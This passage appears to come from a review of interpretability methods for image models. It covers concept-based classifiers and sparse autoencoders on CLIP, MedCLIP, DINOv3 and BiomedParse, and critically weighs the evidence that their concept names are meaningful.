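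In a case study, they inspected and labelled a model's concepts for only ten ImageNet classes. In one example, with a stingray and an electric ray, the labels include "blue dotted ray skin", "dotted ray skin" and "blue/green dots", and one concept is labelled only with a question mark. New directions, like the original features, can evidently overlap or lack a name.

UCBM's ImageNet version also uses the newer ResNet-50 weights, which favour class detectors. Some of its 3,000 concepts may therefore describe single classes, but the paper doesn't measure this. It does give some evidence that the concepts depend on visible parts. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, or the head and neck from one of an ostrich, the image's similarity to the relevant concept fell.

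### Names as part of the calculation

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, built the names into the classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, then had a multimodal language model describe the images that activate each entry and propose concepts. The language model rated the proposals from 1 to 10, giving high scores to concepts that are visible, useful and not based on the background. The classifier expresses each image as a weighted sum of CLIP's representations of the chosen phrases.

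With a large version of CLIP, it reached 84.8% on birds, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same extractor. With CLIP's smaller ResNet-50, it reached 72.0% and the linear classifier 72.1%. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the extractor.

This is not evidence that the names are right. If enough phrases can be combined to rebuild CLIP's representation of an image, the linear classifier will work well whatever the phrases mean. Gong and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which they say supports their concepts. Rejecting background concepts carries a different risk, because if the extractor does use the background, the list of names will no longer show it.

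### Sparse autoencoders on medical images

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. The autoencoder turned MedCLIP's 512 numbers into 8,192 entries, about 30% of which were never active.

To measure whether an entry has one meaning, they calculated the entropy of its correlations with 14 X-ray labels. The entropy is 0 if an entry correlates with only one label and 3.8 if it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for the new entries and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own numbers. This is a small improvement, about the same as going from correlating equally with 5.2 labels to correlating equally with 4.8.

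Renzulli and colleagues also had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, name each entry from the X-rays that activate it most. MedGemma then had to use the name to pick out activating images from a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was above 70% for 21 different names, compared with two for the original numbers.

But the autoencoder has 16 times as many entries, so a higher count is unsurprising. The 21 named entries are 0.26% of its 8,192, while the two named original numbers are 0.39% of 512. The distribution of accuracies is better evidence, since high values were more common for the new entries than for the original numbers or for shuffled names. Many of the names overlap. Four of the 21 mention fluid around the right lung, and several combine two or three findings, as in "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly". Renzulli and colleagues write that medical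 experts still need to validate the results.

Changing the extractor while keeping the same kind of autoencoder gives a more informative comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 910,000 CT and MRI images. It compares DINOv3, a general-purpose extractor, with BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and with a copy of BiomedParse that has random weights.

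They scored each entry by the ten images that activate it most. The score is high if these images show the same organs and if those organs are few. Wesp and colleagues tried 32 settings for each extractor and averaged the ten best entries at each setting:

| Extractor | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356–0.714 |
| BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038–0.202 |

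DINOv3 did much better than BiomedParse, even though it isn't specialised for medical images. Its worst setting scored almost as high as BiomedParse's best. The two extractors also differ in architecture and training method, so the result doesn't show that general photographs are better training material than medical images.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence of meaning. At the best setting, the autoencoder explained 91.5% of the variation in the random network's activations, but classifiers using the entries recognised anatomy only slightly better than chance.

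In a naming test, MedGemma described 100 of the highest-scoring entries from each extractor. In a separate run, it had to pick which of five descriptions matched each entry's images. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's entries and 70 of BiomedParse's, where chance would give 20. This test is less well controlled, because Wesp and colleagues used each extractor's best setting, and DINOv3's allowed only a quarter as many active entries per image as BiomedParse's.

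The wrong descriptions were taken at random from other entries, so many choices were probably as easy as telling an abdomen from a knee. The same model wrote the descriptions and made the judgements, and no radiologist reviewed either. The scans show normal anatomy, so the names mostly describe body regions and types of scan. The study therefore doesn't show whether either extractor has nameable features for disease.
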